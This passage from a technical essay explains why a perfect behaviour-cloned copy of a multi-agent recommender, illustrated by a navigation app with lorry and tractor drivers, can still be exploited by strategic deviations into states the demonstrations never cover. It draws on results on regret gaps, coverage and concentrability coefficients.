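The error can grow even faster when actions are continuous, such as steering angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that it can grow exponentially in H even if the expert is smooth and deterministic and the system damps disturbances by itself. The result applies to learners that are also smooth and deterministic, with exceptions when the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out or the learner uses a more complex kind of policy. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) examines two remedies, committing to short sequences of actions and adding exploration when collecting the data.

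Two 2026 papers give new reasons to query the expert. According to *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, when the expert's answers are noisy, the difficulty of learning from records alone can grow exponentially with the horizon, while querying the expert along the learner's own path keeps it polynomial. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues find that a learner that can query the expert needs to represent only how much reward follows each action under the expert, which can be much simpler than the expert's policy. In their experiments, the method's advantage was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

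These revisions matter for how much data an imitator needs, but they all assume that only the learner's errors take it off the expert's path. Even a method that eliminated those errors would leave the question of the lorry driver open.

### Changes in the outside world and altered inputs

When a flood closes the main road or the council opens a new bridge, the transition function T changes, whatever the learner's policy is. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies imitation under arbitrary changes of this kind, with a learner that can stop. Whether the change counts as covariate shift depends on whether the expert's answers are still right. If the old app would have kept sending cars to a bridge that no longer exists, a faithful copy does the same, and more practice in the old simulator won't help. The learner can at least discover the new consequences of its actions through practice in the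 changed world.

*Altered inputs* are different because they change the learner's view of the road but not the road itself. Someone might pull a cart full of phones along an empty street so that the app registers a jam. Such an attacker can search for the inputs on which the learner does worst, including inputs unlike any in the records. If the expert had a camera on the street and would not have been fooled, the same reading now calls for a different answer than it did in the records, so the shift is not a covariate shift in the readings. If the expert saw only the readings, its answer to them is unchanged, but both the expert and a perfect copy of it are fooled.

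The queue at the village bridge is real, and the app may detect it correctly, so the lorry driver is not deceiving the app.

### People who adapt to a published rule

Economists studied a related problem long before machine learning researchers did. Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976) that a relationship estimated under one government policy may break down under another, because people's decisions depend on the policy they expect. For instance, households that saved most of a temporary tax cut may spend most of a permanent one. This argument, known as the Lucas critique, led economists to look for quantities that a new policy leaves unchanged, such as preferences. Good estimates of drivers' preferences would help the navigation company predict who will leave the main road, but would not show how the old app would have responded.

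Hardt, Megiddo, Papadimitriou and Wootters (2016) gave the problem a precise form for machine learning in *Strategic Classification*. An institution publishes a classifier f, with f(x) = 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. A person with features x then presents the features x′ that maximise

f(x′) − c(x, x′),

where c is the cost of changing x into x′. This is a best response to the published rule. Suppose a bank wants to lend to people with a credit score of at least 600, and that raising the score by one point costs a person 0.05 without making them any more likely to repay. Acceptance instead of rejection is worth 2, so anyone up to 40 points short will make up the difference, and a cutoff of 600 lets in people whose real score is 560. A bank that knows the costs can publish a cutoff of 640 instead. Those who reach it are then the people it wanted, although many of them have to pay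 to prove it.

An applicant who shows a score of 640 now may be like one who showed 600 before, so the right answer for a given score has changed. This is therefore not covariate shift in the scores that the bank sees.

Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020) generalised the idea in *Performative Prediction*. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that arises once a model with parameters θ is in use. A model is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest expected loss on the data that it itself brings about:

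θ_S minimises E_{z∼D(θ_S)}[loss(z; θ)] over θ.

It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would do better after people had responded to that other model:

θ_O minimises E_{z∼D(θ)}[loss(z; θ)] over θ.

In the definition of stability the distribution stays fixed while θ varies. In the definition of optimality it moves with θ.

A stable forecast may not be optimal. Suppose an app publishes the probability θ that a filling station will run out of petrol today. The warning makes drivers fill up early, so the true probability is 0.2 + 0.5θ. The forecast θ = 0.4 is stable because publishing it makes the true probability 0.4. Its expected squared error is 0.24. Publishing θ = 0 is optimal, with an expected squared error of 0.2, even though the forecast is false, because fewer drivers fill up early and the outcome is easier to predict. If the company retrains on each day's outcomes, starting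 at 0.2, its forecasts go to 0.3, 0.35 and so on towards 0.4. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable point if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the loss function is well-behaved, but it may never reach the optimal one.

One could treat the lorry driver as a case of performative prediction, with D(σ) as the distribution of plays when an agent chooses its best response to the mediator σ. A bank eventually learns who repaid, and the petrol app learns whether the station ran dry, so each round of use produces new correct answers to train on. But when a driver deviates under the new app, the company sees the resulting traffic and gets no new recommendation from the old app. The driver's payoff also depends on a series of later recommendations, whereas in the basic model of strategic classification a person acts once and receives one decision.

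### The five sources compared

In the table, "unseen states" are states that the expert's play never reaches or, where there is no expert, inputs unlike the training data. "Imitation error" is the error in states that the expert's play does reach or, for published rules, the prediction error on the original data.

| Source of the shift | Who causes it? | Does it depend on the learner's policy? | Does it depend on what the learner would do in unseen states? | Does it vanish as imitation error goes to zero? | Does practice in the environment cure it? |
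|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the outside world | Nature, or someone outside the game | No | No | No | Only practice in the changed world helps |
| The learner's own mistakes | The learner | Yes | Not for the first mistake, but for what follows | Yes | Largely |
| Adaptation to a published rule | The people whom the rule judges | Yes | Often | No | Partly; retraining can reach a stable rule |
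| Altered inputs | Someone who controls what the learner observes | Yes, if the attacker studies the learner | Often | No | Only against attacks that occur in practice |
| Strategic deviation | An agent in the game | Yes | Yes | No | No, because the expert's answers are still missing |

The fourth column explains most of the difference between a deviation and a mistake. The lorry driver's gain depends on what the app tells everyone else once the queue has formed, so the learner's behaviour in an unrecorded state helps determine whether anyone brings that state about. When the learner reaches unseen states through its own mistakes, bad behaviour there does harm only in the small fraction of plays in which it slips, which is why ε multiplies everything in Ross and Bagnell's bound. But a driver who gains from the detour can take it every time.

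### An expert that remembers

So far the expert's recommendation has depended only on the current state, as Tang and colleagues assume. Many sensible experts would violate this assumption, because one way to deter deviations is to punish them later.

Suppose Ana and Ben commute for 100 days, and the old app sends both to the ring road every day, which takes them 15 minutes each. If either of them ever takes the tunnel instead, the app sends the other one through the tunnel on all later days and keeps the driver who deviated on the ring road, which then takes 25 minutes a day. Taking the tunnel saves Ana 5 minutes once but adds 10 minutes to her commute on every remaining day. Her best deviation is to take the tunnel only on the last day, so the expert's regret is 5 minutes in total.

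Both drivers obeyed while the company was recording. The roads are empty each morning, so the state is just the day number. The records cover all 100 states, and in each the expert recommends the ring road to both drivers. A clone without memory learns this with zero imitation error. But Ana can now take the tunnel every day without consequences and save 500 minutes in total, while Ben's journey takes 25 minutes instead of 15.

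After Ana's first deviation, the states occur exactly as often as before but the right action in them has changed, which is the reverse of covariate shift. Reweighting the records cannot help, because the weights are all 1, and neither can covering more states, because the records already cover all of them.

The label becomes correct again if the state includes the relevant history, which here is the day and who deviated first, if anyone. "Day 41, nobody has deviated" and "day 41, Ana deviated" are then different states. The expert has one fixed answer for each, but the records contain only the first state. The missing information is now a gap in the data, which the company could in principle fill by asking the expert. The question would have to mention Ana's deviation, because otherwise the expert would answer as if she had obeyed.

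It is not always clear how much history to include. With two drivers and two roads there are four joint actions a day, and over a million possible histories after ten days. In this example it is enough to record who deviated first, but to choose that, the company has to know what the old app keeps track of. It can't learn this from the records, because nobody deviates in them. Rohatgi and colleagues mention a memoryless learner with a history-dependent expert as a case in which the learner cannot represent the expert. Usually one would hope to notice this as a poor fit to the data, but here the fit is perfect. Giving the learner more history is also risky, because it can use its past actions as a shortcut for predicting the next one, as in the braking car example.

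## Why a perfect copy of the expert can still be exploited

Suppose that the expert has no memory, and that the company has so many records that its learner matches the expert exactly in every state they contain. The two occupancy measures are then equal, and each agent earns the same under the copy as under the expert as long as everyone obeys. To show what can still go wrong, Tang and colleagues split the gain from a deviation φᵢ into three terms:

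Jᵢ(π_{σ,φᵢ}) − Jᵢ(π_σ) = deviation term + expert term + value term.

- The *deviation term*, Jᵢ(π_{σ,φᵢ}) − Jᵢ(π_{σ_E,φᵢ}), is how much more the deviating agent earns against the learner than against the expert.
- The *expert term*, Jᵢ(π_{σ_E,φᵢ}) − Jᵢ(π_{σ_E}), is what the same deviation would have gained against the expert.
- The *value term*, Jᵢ(π_{σ_E}) − Jᵢ(π_σ), is what the agent loses through the change of policy when everyone obeys.

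Adding the three terms cancels the intermediate values, so the equation holds for every learner and every deviation. Training cannot change the expert term, and ordinary imitation methods reduce the value term. The deviation term is new, and it depends on what the learner recommends in the states that φᵢ leads to, which may not appear in the records.

### A ten-step example

A lorry driver and a tractor driver use the app for ten steps. On the main road, the lorry driver earns 0.5 a step. The lorry can turn off only at the junction at step 1. If it does, the driver still earns 0.5 for that step, then spends the other nine in the village, which none of the recorded plays include.

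In the village, the old app would have sent the tractor over the one-lane bridge just ahead of the lorry, and the lorry driver would have earned 0 a step. The copy has no records to go by and happens to send the tractor up a side road, so the lorry driver earns 1 a step. The tractor driver earns the same on every road and so has no reason to disobey.

| Lorry driver's total reward | Under the old app | Under the copy |
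|---|---|---|
| Stay on the main road | 5 | 5 |
| Turn off at step 1 | 0.5 | 9.5 |

The deviation term is 9.5 − 0.5 = 9, the expert term is 0.5 − 5 = −4.5, and the value term is 5 − 5 = 0. They add up to a gain of 4.5. Nobody could gain by deviating under the old app, so its regret was 0 and the regret gap is 4.5. With H steps instead of ten, the gain is (H − 1)/2, so doubling the number of steps roughly doubles the lorry driver's gain from the copy's one mistake.

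For a perfect copy the value term is always zero. The gain from any deviation is then the deviation term plus the gain against the expert, and the latter is at most the expert's regret. It follows that

R_Φ(σ) − R_Φ(σ_E) ≤ the largest deviation term over all agents and deviations.

If a deviation keeps the game within the recorded states, its deviation term is zero, because the copy and the expert make the same recommendations there. A perfect copy is therefore more exploitable than the expert only through deviations that lead to unrecorded states. A one-shot game such as Chicken has no such states, so a perfect copy has exactly the expert's regret.

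### Equal occupancy measures, linear regret

Tang and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.3 that there is a Markov game in which an expert and a learner have identical occupancy measures, yet the regret gap grows linearly with H, the worst possible rate.

Their game has two players who share the same reward and choose among three actions, a₁, a₂ and a₃. In the starting state s₀, the expert recommends a₁ to both, which leads to a path with zero reward. If player 1 switches to a₂, the game moves to a state s₁ that the expert's play never reaches. From s₁, the game enters a second path, with a reward of 1 per step, if player 1 chooses a₂ and player 2 chooses a₁. The expert recommends a₃ to both players in s₁. When player 2 plays a₃, the game moves to the zero-reward path whatever player 1 does, so player 1 gains nothing by going to s₁. The copy instead recommends a₁ to both players in s₁. Player 1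 can then play a₂ in both s₀ and s₁ and receive a reward of 1 in each of H − 2 steps. The expert's regret is 0 and the copy's is H − 2, or 8 in a game of ten steps.

Because the players share the reward, player 2 also earns those 8 points. The theorem shows that the copy's plan is unstable, since player 1 gains by deviating from it, but the deviation harms nobody in this game. It would take a different example to show that a copy can leave an obedient agent worse off.

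The copy in Theorem 4.3 happens to recommend the wrong action in s₁, but another copy that fits the records equally well could have recommended a₃. Tang and colleagues remark that even with infinitely many demonstrations, the learner would not know how the expert behaves in states like s₁, so it cannot minimise the regret gap. Proving this requires showing that *every* learner fails in at least one game, which takes a family of games that look the same in the records but require different recommendations.

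### The argument in premises

Suppose the tractor can take any of four roads, and only one of them holds up the lorry. There are then four versions of the game, depending on which road that is. In each version, the old app would have sent the tractor down that road if the lorry had turned off, but the lorry never did, so the records are the same in all four. Whatever probabilities the learner gives to the roads, at least one road gets an average probability of 1/4 or less over the nine steps. In the version where that road is the one that holds up the lorry, the lorry driver earns at least 0.5 + 9 × 0.75 = 7.25 by turning off, which is at least 2.25 more than by obeying.

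The general argument has five premises:

1. An agent acting alone can bring about a state that the expert's play never reaches.
2. What this agent earns afterwards depends on what the learner recommends to the others there.
3. The expert's recommendation would have made the deviation unprofitable, but some other recommendation makes it pay.
4. Everything the learner knows fits several games equally well, and the expert's recommendation differs between them.
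5. No single recommendation, and no random mixture of them, keeps the deviator's gain small in all of these games.

If all five hold, for any learner there is a game in which the learner copies the recorded behaviour perfectly and still has large regret.

The premises fail in some games. If the expert visits every state, a deviation cannot lead to an unrecorded one. If each agent's expert policy is best for it whatever the others do, it cannot gain by deviating, whatever the others are recommended to do. Critics usually dispute the last two premises instead, by pointing to something else the learner knows or to a recommendation that would be safe in every case.

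### If the learner knows the transitions

A company with a good traffic simulator can work out where each action leads, which its records alone may not show. Freihaut and colleagues point out that in the game of Theorem 4.3, a learner that knows the transitions can see that a₃ leads from s₁ back to the recorded path whatever the other player does. The learner can choose a₃ for that reason, without knowing that the expert would have done the same, and its Nash gap is then zero.

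Their Theorem 3.2 uses a zero-sum game to show that this rescue does not work in general. Whatever one player gains by exploiting the copy, the other loses. In the first state, the expert's pair of actions leads to a reward of 0 at every later step, and any other pair leads to a gateway state that the records do not contain. Each player has one safe action at the gateway. If either player takes it, the rewards stay at 0. If neither does, one player loses 1 to the other at every later step. Under the expert's policy, both players take their safe actions at the gateway, so neither gains by deviating alone to reach it.

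If each player has |A| actions, this game has |A| versions, each with a different safe action. No record includes the gateway, so the learner's policy there must be the same in every version, and it picks the safe action with probability 1/|A| on average across them. In at least one version the learner does no better than this average, so its expected Nash gap is of order 1/(1−γ), however much data it has.

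Knowing the transitions does not help the learner because every pair of actions at the gateway leads to a separate state, and none of these states appears in the records. The learner can tell where each action leads, but not which of these states give rewards, or to which agents. Similarly, a map of the village shows which road would put the tractor in front of the lorry, but not whether the lorry driver would mind the delay, which might not bother someone paid by the hour.

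The result therefore depends on the learner knowing neither the rewards nor the expert's off-path behaviour. A learner that knew both the rewards and the transitions could compute an equilibrium of this zero-sum game without any demonstrations, but that would not be imitation learning.

Freihaut and colleagues observe that this reverses the known results for single agents. With one agent, knowing the transitions can reduce the number of demonstrations needed by a factor of about √H, while querying the expert doesn't help in the worst case. With several agents, knowing the transitions may not help at all, and querying the expert can allow learning to succeed where it would otherwise fail.

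### If the learner can practise

Practice seems more promising than a map because the learner can try out the lorry's detour and see what follows, but inverse reinforcement learning doesn't train a perfect copy to choose between sending the tractor over the bridge and up the side road. The method compares the learner with the expert under a whole class of reward functions, and trains the learner until no function in the class gives the expert a higher total reward. A perfect copy has the expert's occupancy measure, so the totals are equal under every function and the training error is already zero, whichever route the copy chooses for the tractor.

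Generative adversarial imitation learning, a popular method introduced by Ho and Ermon (2016), has the same limitation. It trains a classifier to distinguish the learner's states and actions from the expert's, and trains the learner to fool the classifier. Bergerault and colleagues explain that this amounts to matching the learner's occupancy measure to the expert's, plus a bonus for policies with some randomness in their actions. The bonus depends only on the states the learner visits, so it has no effect on the village either.

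In practice, a learner makes mistakes early in training and wanders into unrecorded states. The classifier marks these as unlike the expert's, and the learner learns to return to familiar ones. This is useful, but the learner practises only with agents who obey its recommendations. It may learn to bring a lorry back to the main road by recommending that the driver turn round, which works only if the driver wants to.

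The regret gap has the same bound for practice as for cloning, and this reflects a real limit. Tang and colleagues show this with a variant of their game in which the expert does reach s₁, but rarely. In that game, a learner with a small matching error after practice can have as much regret as a clone with an error of the same order.

A company could go further and let the learner observe the drivers' payoffs, for instance by measuring their journey times and asking what they care about. It could then search for recommendations that make the detour unprofitable. This would answer the argument, but the learner would need the information that demonstrations were supposed to replace.

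### What equilibrium play leaves open

The company may also have reason to believe that the old app's recommendations were an equilibrium. In that case, the lorry driver could not gain by turning off, so the old app would have held the driver's reward to at most 4.5 over the nine steps in the village, or 0.5 a step. But the learner doesn't know the driver's reward function, so it can't work out which recommendations to the tractor would do that. All four versions of the game with four roads have an equilibrium expert, and the learner still can't use the records to tell which version it is in.

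An equilibrium also puts few conditions on what happens off the path. In a variant of the example, the tractor driver dislikes the bridge and earns 0.2 a step on it in the village, compared with 0.4 on a side road. The old app's plan is still an equilibrium, because as long as the lorry stays on the main road, the tractor driver never has to cross the bridge in front of it. If the lorry did turn off, however, the tractor driver could gain 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 by disobeying, and the lorry would get through.

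The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter concept in 1965 to exclude such empty threats. In a *subgame perfect equilibrium*, the players' policies must form an equilibrium from every point where a subgame begins, including points that play never reaches. In a Markov game where everyone sees the state, this means the recommendations must be worth following from every state onwards. The old app fails this test in the changed example. Regret as Tang and colleagues define it does not detect the failure, because it is calculated with one agent deviating and all the others obeying, even in a state where they would rather not.

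If the company somehow knew that the old app was subgame perfect, the learner would have to find recommendations that the tractor driver is willing to follow in the village. In the original example, the tractor driver earns the same on every road and so is willing to follow any recommendation. Sending the tractor up a side road is equilibrium play for the nine village steps considered alone. It is a bad recommendation only because it gives the lorry driver a reason to enter the village at step 1. To detect this, the learner needs data on what the lorry driver earns on both routes.

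In the cases so far, the expert's play was an equilibrium. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Drew Fudenberg and David Levine, 1993) questions whether we can infer an equilibrium from observed behaviour. People learn what others do by watching them, but they can't watch what others would have done in situations that never came up. In a *self-confirming equilibrium*, each player does what is best given their beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens on the path of play. Their beliefs about what would happen off the path can be wrong, and experience doesn't correct them because play never goes there.

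Lorry drivers may have kept to the main road under the old app because they believed the village was slow, when the app would have cleared it for them. If so, the expert's regret would be 4.5 instead of 0, and a copy with a regret gap of zero would be just as exploitable. The records would look the same whether or not the drivers were right, so a company that treats years of obedience as proof of an equilibrium may be relying on drivers' habits.

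The same concept suggests that a flawed copy might go unexploited for a while. Drivers see no change when the new app replaces the old one, because the two agree in every state that comes up. They still believe that a tractor will block the bridge, so they stay on the main road and don't find out that this is no longer true. The copy's weakness has no effect until someone tries the detour, by accident or out of curiosity, and tells the others. A companion paper, *Steady State Learning and Nash Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993), shows that players who live long and are very patient experiment enough for their play to approach a Nash equilibrium. Only one of a city's thousands of drivers has to discover the shortcut, so I would not expect such a weakness to stay hidden for long on busy roads.

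### If a neural network fills the gaps

The proofs treat states as labels with nothing in common, so learning about one state gives no information about another. But a neural network can generalize between similar states. If the records contain queues at other one-lane bridges, it may respond sensibly to a queue at this one. Theorem 3.2 covers neural networks because it applies to every learning algorithm, but it shows only that each algorithm fails in some game, not that such games are common. Real road networks have far more regularity than a gateway where every pair of actions leads to a unique state.

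There are still two reasons to doubt that generalisation solves the problem. The first is that the behaviour that deters a deviation is often unlike the behaviour seen when nobody deviates. On every recorded day, the old app kept vehicles out of each other's way. A network that learns this pattern well will extend it to the village and send the tractor up the side road, which is the mistake in the ten-step example. The old app would instead put the tractor in front of a lorry, which is unlike anything in the records.

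The other reason is that a deviator can choose which unfamiliar situations the network faces. Supervised learning aims for a low average error, and a network that responds badly to 1 per cent of unfamiliar situations would be good by that standard. If there are 1,000 possible detours, that error rate leaves ten that benefit the deviator. The lorry driver needs only one of them and can take it every day. How hard such a detour is to find is an empirical question that depends on the network and on how much effort the deviators put in.

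### If the learner falls back on a cautious default

A learner that recognises a state missing from the demonstrations could follow a safe rule instead of guessing what the expert would have done. One such rule is to return to the recorded path. This works in the game of Theorem 4.3 if the learner knows the transitions, but it fails at Freihaut and colleagues' gateway and in the village, because the learner cannot get back to the path from either place.

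Choosing at random is another, and the counting version of behaviour cloning does this anyway. If the learner picks the road that holds up the lorry with probability p at each step, the lorry driver's gain from turning off is

0.5 + 9(1 − p) − 5 = 4.5 − 9p.

With two roads to choose from, p is 1/2 and the gain is zero, so the random rule is safe. The gain rises to 2.25 with four roads and 3.6 with ten. The rule is safe with two roads because the lorry driver gives up a reward of 0.5 a step by leaving the main road. At the gateway in Theorem 3.2, the players give up nothing by leaving the path because their reward on it is 0, so there is no safety margin.

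The learner could also try to hold any deviator to the lowest possible reward. This is sound in a two-player zero-sum game with known rewards, because each player has a strategy that limits the other to the value of the game. Without the rewards, the learner does not know which recommendations punish whom. Punishing by default would also delay a driver who took the wrong turning by mistake, and would rely on the other drivers to carry out the punishment. If several drivers could have caused the queue, the learner may not know which of them to punish.

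Defaults can therefore reduce the damage, and may remove it in a game with few actions and a high-payoff path. But no default is safe in every game, because the family in Theorem 3.2 includes a bad case for each one.

### When exact matching is enough

Bergerault and colleagues ask when a learner that exactly matches an expert playing a Nash equilibrium is certain to have learned an equilibrium. They distinguish matching how often each state occurs from matching how often each state and joint action occur together.

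If the expert visits every state, matching its occupancy measure over states and actions is enough to give the learner a Nash gap of zero. The occupancy measure determines the policy in every visited state, so the learner has the expert's policy everywhere, and the expert's Nash gap is zero.

The guarantee fails when the expert leaves some states unvisited. Bergerault and colleagues show this by extending the game of Theorem 4.3 to an infinite horizon, where the Nash gap again grows in proportion to 1/(1−γ). Visiting every state is a strong requirement, and even then the guarantee holds only for an exact match. If a small error remains, how often the expert visits each state also matters.

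Matching the states alone is not enough even if the expert visits all of them. The counterexample has three states, two players who share the same reward, and two actions each. The play starts in each state with equal probability, so every policy visits every state. The expert always has both players choose a₁. The learner has player 1 choose a₁ and player 2 choose a₂. Both policies spend a third of the time in each state, but they move between the states by different transitions, and the rewards belong to the transitions. The expert's policy earns 2/3 a step on average. The learner's earns −1 a step, the worst possible reward. Player 2 can restore the expert's play by switching to a₁, so the Nash gap is at least

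(2/3 + 1)/(1−γ) = (5/3)/(1−γ).

At γ = 0.99 this is about 167, when no Nash gap can exceed 200.

Unlike the lorry driver's detour, this failure doesn't require anyone to reach an unrecorded state. The learner already does badly when everyone follows its recommendations, with a value gap that is also 167. A test with obedient agents would therefore expose the failure, provided the test measured rewards and not just traffic. The counterexample shows a risk of methods that imitate from states only, such as from video or counts of cars on each street. If the company in the navigation example had kept the traffic counts but thrown away the recommendations, it could reproduce every count exactly and still send drivers the wrong way.

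## How much of the game the demonstrations must cover

A perfect copy can be more exploitable than the expert only through states that the expert never visits. The simplest remedy is to assume that there are no such states. Tang and colleagues call this β-coverage: there is a number β > 0 such that, for every state s,

d^{π_{σ_E}}(s) ≥ β.

This requirement is demanding. The probabilities of all states sum to 1, so β is at most 1/|S|, where |S| is the number of states. If ten cars can each be on any of 100 road segments, they have 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ joint positions, so 1/β is at least 10²⁰.

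### The price of a rare state

Even with β-coverage, a learner with a small imitation error can have large regret. The size of the regret depends on how much damage one wrong step can do, which Tang and colleagues measure by *recoverability*. Suppose agent i uses a deviation φᵢ and everyone else follows the expert. The *advantage* of a joint action in some state is the change in agent i's expected future reward if the agents play that joint action once and then return to these strategies. A game is u-recoverable if no advantage exceeds u in absolute value, for any state, joint action, step, agent or deviation.

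In the ten-step example with the lorry and the tractor, one wrong recommendation to the tractor in the village is worth 1 to the lorry driver if the tractor is back on the bridge at the next step. A wrong recommendation at the junction has a larger effect because a lorry that turns off cannot return. The difference between 5 and 0.5 makes u at least 4.5. In the worst case, u can be of order H, as in DAgger's guarantee. Tang and colleagues give the example of a car crash from which even the expert could not recover for the rest of the play.

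Now let ε be the learner's average error in the states that the expert visits. When agent i deviates against the learner, play may reach some states much more often. No state can have a probability above 1, however, and the expert gives each state at least β, so the deviation makes no state more than 1/β times as frequent as in the data. Therefore

Σ_s d^{π_{σ,φᵢ}}(s) · error(s) ≤ (1/β) · Σ_s d^{π_{σ_E}}(s) · error(s) ≤ ε/β.

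Each error contributes at most u and there are H steps, so the deviation term is at most of order εuH/β. The same argument, applied when every agent obeys, bounds the value term, and the expert term is at most the expert's regret. The regret gap of joint behaviour cloning is therefore of order εuH/β.

Because regret can never exceed 2H, this bound is informative only if ε is well below β/u. So the average error must be smaller than the frequency of the rarest state. If it is larger, the learner could make all its mistakes in that state, and a deviator could go there every time.

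Tang and colleagues show that this can happen, using a variant of the game in Theorem 4.3. In this variant, the expert reaches s₁ with probability 2β. There, it recommends a₃ to both players half the time, which leads to the path without rewards, and otherwise recommends the pair of actions that leads to the rewarding path. The learner shifts some probability from the a₃ recommendation to a₁ for both players, and player 1 can exploit this by playing a₂ instead.

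When H = 100, β = 0.01, u = 22 and ε = 0.0001, obedient play reaches s₁ in 2 per cent of plays and spends one step there. The learner can therefore replace the a₃ recommendation entirely with an average error of just 0.0001. A player that always heads for s₁ then gains 10 more than it would against the expert. Without the factor 1/β, the bound would be of order 0.2.

In this example, β is the probability of a state at the one step where it can occur. Under the definition above, which averages over all H steps, β is H times smaller, and the same game gives a gap of order εu/β. So the example shows that the factor 1/β is unavoidable, but it matches the factor H only if β is defined at a single step.

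Joint inverse reinforcement learning has a bound of the same order. If the class of reward functions is complete, an average matching error of ε means the learner's and expert's occupancy measures differ by at most ε in total. The learner's average disagreement with the expert in recorded states is then at most 2ε, and the argument for cloning applies again. Practice doesn't help, because obedient agents visit s₁ as rarely in practice as they did in the demonstrations.

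### Covering only the deviations that pay

β-coverage is stricter than it needs to be. Many joint positions of ten cars could arise only if several drivers deviated together, and others lie on detours that no driver would want to take. In *Learning Equilibria from Data*, Freihaut and colleagues replaced it with a condition on best responses, for two players with opposed rewards.

Let E₁ and E₂ be the expert's policies for the two players, which form a Nash equilibrium, and let ρ_h(s) be the share of the records that are in state s at step h. For any pair of policies (π₁, π₂), let b₂ be a best response to π₁ and b₁ a best response to π₂. The *concentrability coefficient* C(π₁, π₂) is the largest value, over all states, steps and best responses, of the two ratios

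d_h^{E₁,b₂}(s) / ρ_h(s) and d_h^{b₁,E₂}(s) / ρ_h(s).

If the data reach a state 1 per cent of the time and a deviation always reaches it, the ratio is 1/0.01 = 100. If the deviation reaches it half the time, the ratio is 50. If the data never reach it and the deviation does, the ratio is infinite. The later definition of the coefficient takes the larger of the two players' ratios, while the original adds them, which changes the coefficient by at most a factor of 2.

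In both ratios the deviator is paired with the expert, although b₁ and b₂ may be best responses to someone else. This is because the proof fixes the deviator's policy and measures how much more the deviator earns when the learner replaces the expert. That difference is at most a sum of the learner's errors over the states that the deviator and the expert reach together.

The coefficient C(E₁, E₂) covers best responses to the expert. It is at most 1/β when the data come from the expert's own play, and it can be finite even when β is zero. C_max is the maximum of C(π₁, π₂) over all pairs of policies, so it covers best responses to any policy the learner might learn.

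The cloning bound in *Learning Equilibria from Data* contains the coefficient of the learned policies π̂₁ and π̂₂ themselves. With probability at least 1 − δ, the Nash gap is at most

C(π̂₁, π̂₂) · 8/(1−γ)² · √( |S| |A| log²(2|S|/δ) / N ),

where N is the number of recorded plays and |A| the number of actions of the player who has more. Freihaut and colleagues remarked that with unlimited data this coefficient equals C(E₁, E₂). That would be good news, since C(E₁, E₂) takes its lowest value if each expert policy is the only best response to the other. But unlimited data make the learner match the expert only in the states that the data contain, and a best response to the learner may go elsewhere. The remark left open whether a finite C(E₁, E₂) is enough.

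### A deviation that loses against the expert

Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues (2025), in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, answered that question in the negative with a game of only three states. Play begins in the start state, where player 2 alone decides what happens next. One of its actions leads to a second state, where both players earn 0. The other leads to a third state, where the players face each other in a small game. In their experiment, player 1 earns the following there, and player 2 earns the negative:

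| Player 1's reward | Player 2: first action | Player 2: second action |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Player 1: other action | 0 | −12 |

The expert always picks the safe action for player 1. Against the expert, player 2 would lose 1 by entering the third state, so it stays out and gets 0, and the demonstrations never include that state. A clone with no data on the third state picks each action there with probability 1/2. Against the clone, player 2 can enter, choose its second action and earn (12 − 1)/2 = 5.5 on average.

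Player 2's only best response to the expert leads to the second state, which the records cover fully, so C(E₁, E₂) is 1. Its best response to the clone leads to the third state, which the records do not cover, so C_max is infinite. A different default would not help in general, because the records would look the same if player 1's two actions swapped roles.

Freihaut and colleagues call a deviation *rational* if an equilibrium opponent could not exploit it, and *irrational* if such an opponent could. C(E₁, E₂) covers only rational deviations, while C_max covers both kinds. The word "irrational" is a little misleading, because entering the third state is player 2's best response to the clone, and therefore a strategic deviation. It is irrational only when judged against the expert that the clone has replaced.

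The lorry driver's detour is of the same kind. Under the old app it would have earned 0.5 instead of 5, so no best response to the old app included it. In the gateway game in Theorem 3.2, by contrast, players lose nothing by leaving the path, so leaving is also a best response to the expert, and C(E₁, E₂) is already infinite. A company that checks only for detours on which drivers would have lost nothing under the old app will catch deviations like those in the gateway game but miss the lorry driver's.

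In the cloning experiment, Freihaut and colleagues set the share of records that reach the third state to 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, which makes C_max equal to 1, 2, 4 and infinity. The clone needs to see the expert's choice in that state only once to learn the safe action, so it stops being exploitable after an average of 1, 2 or 4 records, and remains exploitable when the share is 0. They obtained these curves by simulating the waiting time until the first visit, so the experiment illustrates the arithmetic but provides little evidence about how cloning behaves in richer games.

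The positive shares also need an explanation, because this expert never enters the third state in its own play. The data can contain that state only if someone else brings the game there and lets the expert act. The company could get such records if some drivers had ignored the old app for their own reasons while it kept recommending routes to everyone else, and these would be more useful than records from years in which every driver obeyed.

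### How many records a learner needs

For their lower bound, Freihaut and colleagues put a version of Matching Pennies in the third state. Player 1 earns 1 + Δ if both players choose their first action, 1 if both choose their second, and −1 if they differ. In equilibrium, each player picks its first action with probability 1/(2 + Δ/2), and player 1 earns Δ/(4 + Δ) on average. With Δ = 0.5, the probability is about 0.44 and player 1's average payoff is about 0.11.

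The learner does not know whether Δ is ε or 2ε. For small ε, the expert's probabilities in these two versions differ by only about ε/8, so telling them apart is like telling apart two coins with slightly different biases, which takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses. Only one record in C_max shows the third state, so the learner needs on the order of

C_max / ε²

records to bring the Nash gap down to order ε. With a ratio of 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 records, leaving out constants.

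If C_max is infinite, the records contain no tosses. Freihaut and colleagues set ε to 1/4 and let the players repeat the third state's game for the rest of the play. They conclude that for every algorithm working from fixed data, there is a game with a finite C(E₁, E₂) in which the expected Nash gap is at least (H − 1)/60. This bound is small, only 1.65 for H = 100, but it grows with the horizon and no amount of data reduces it.

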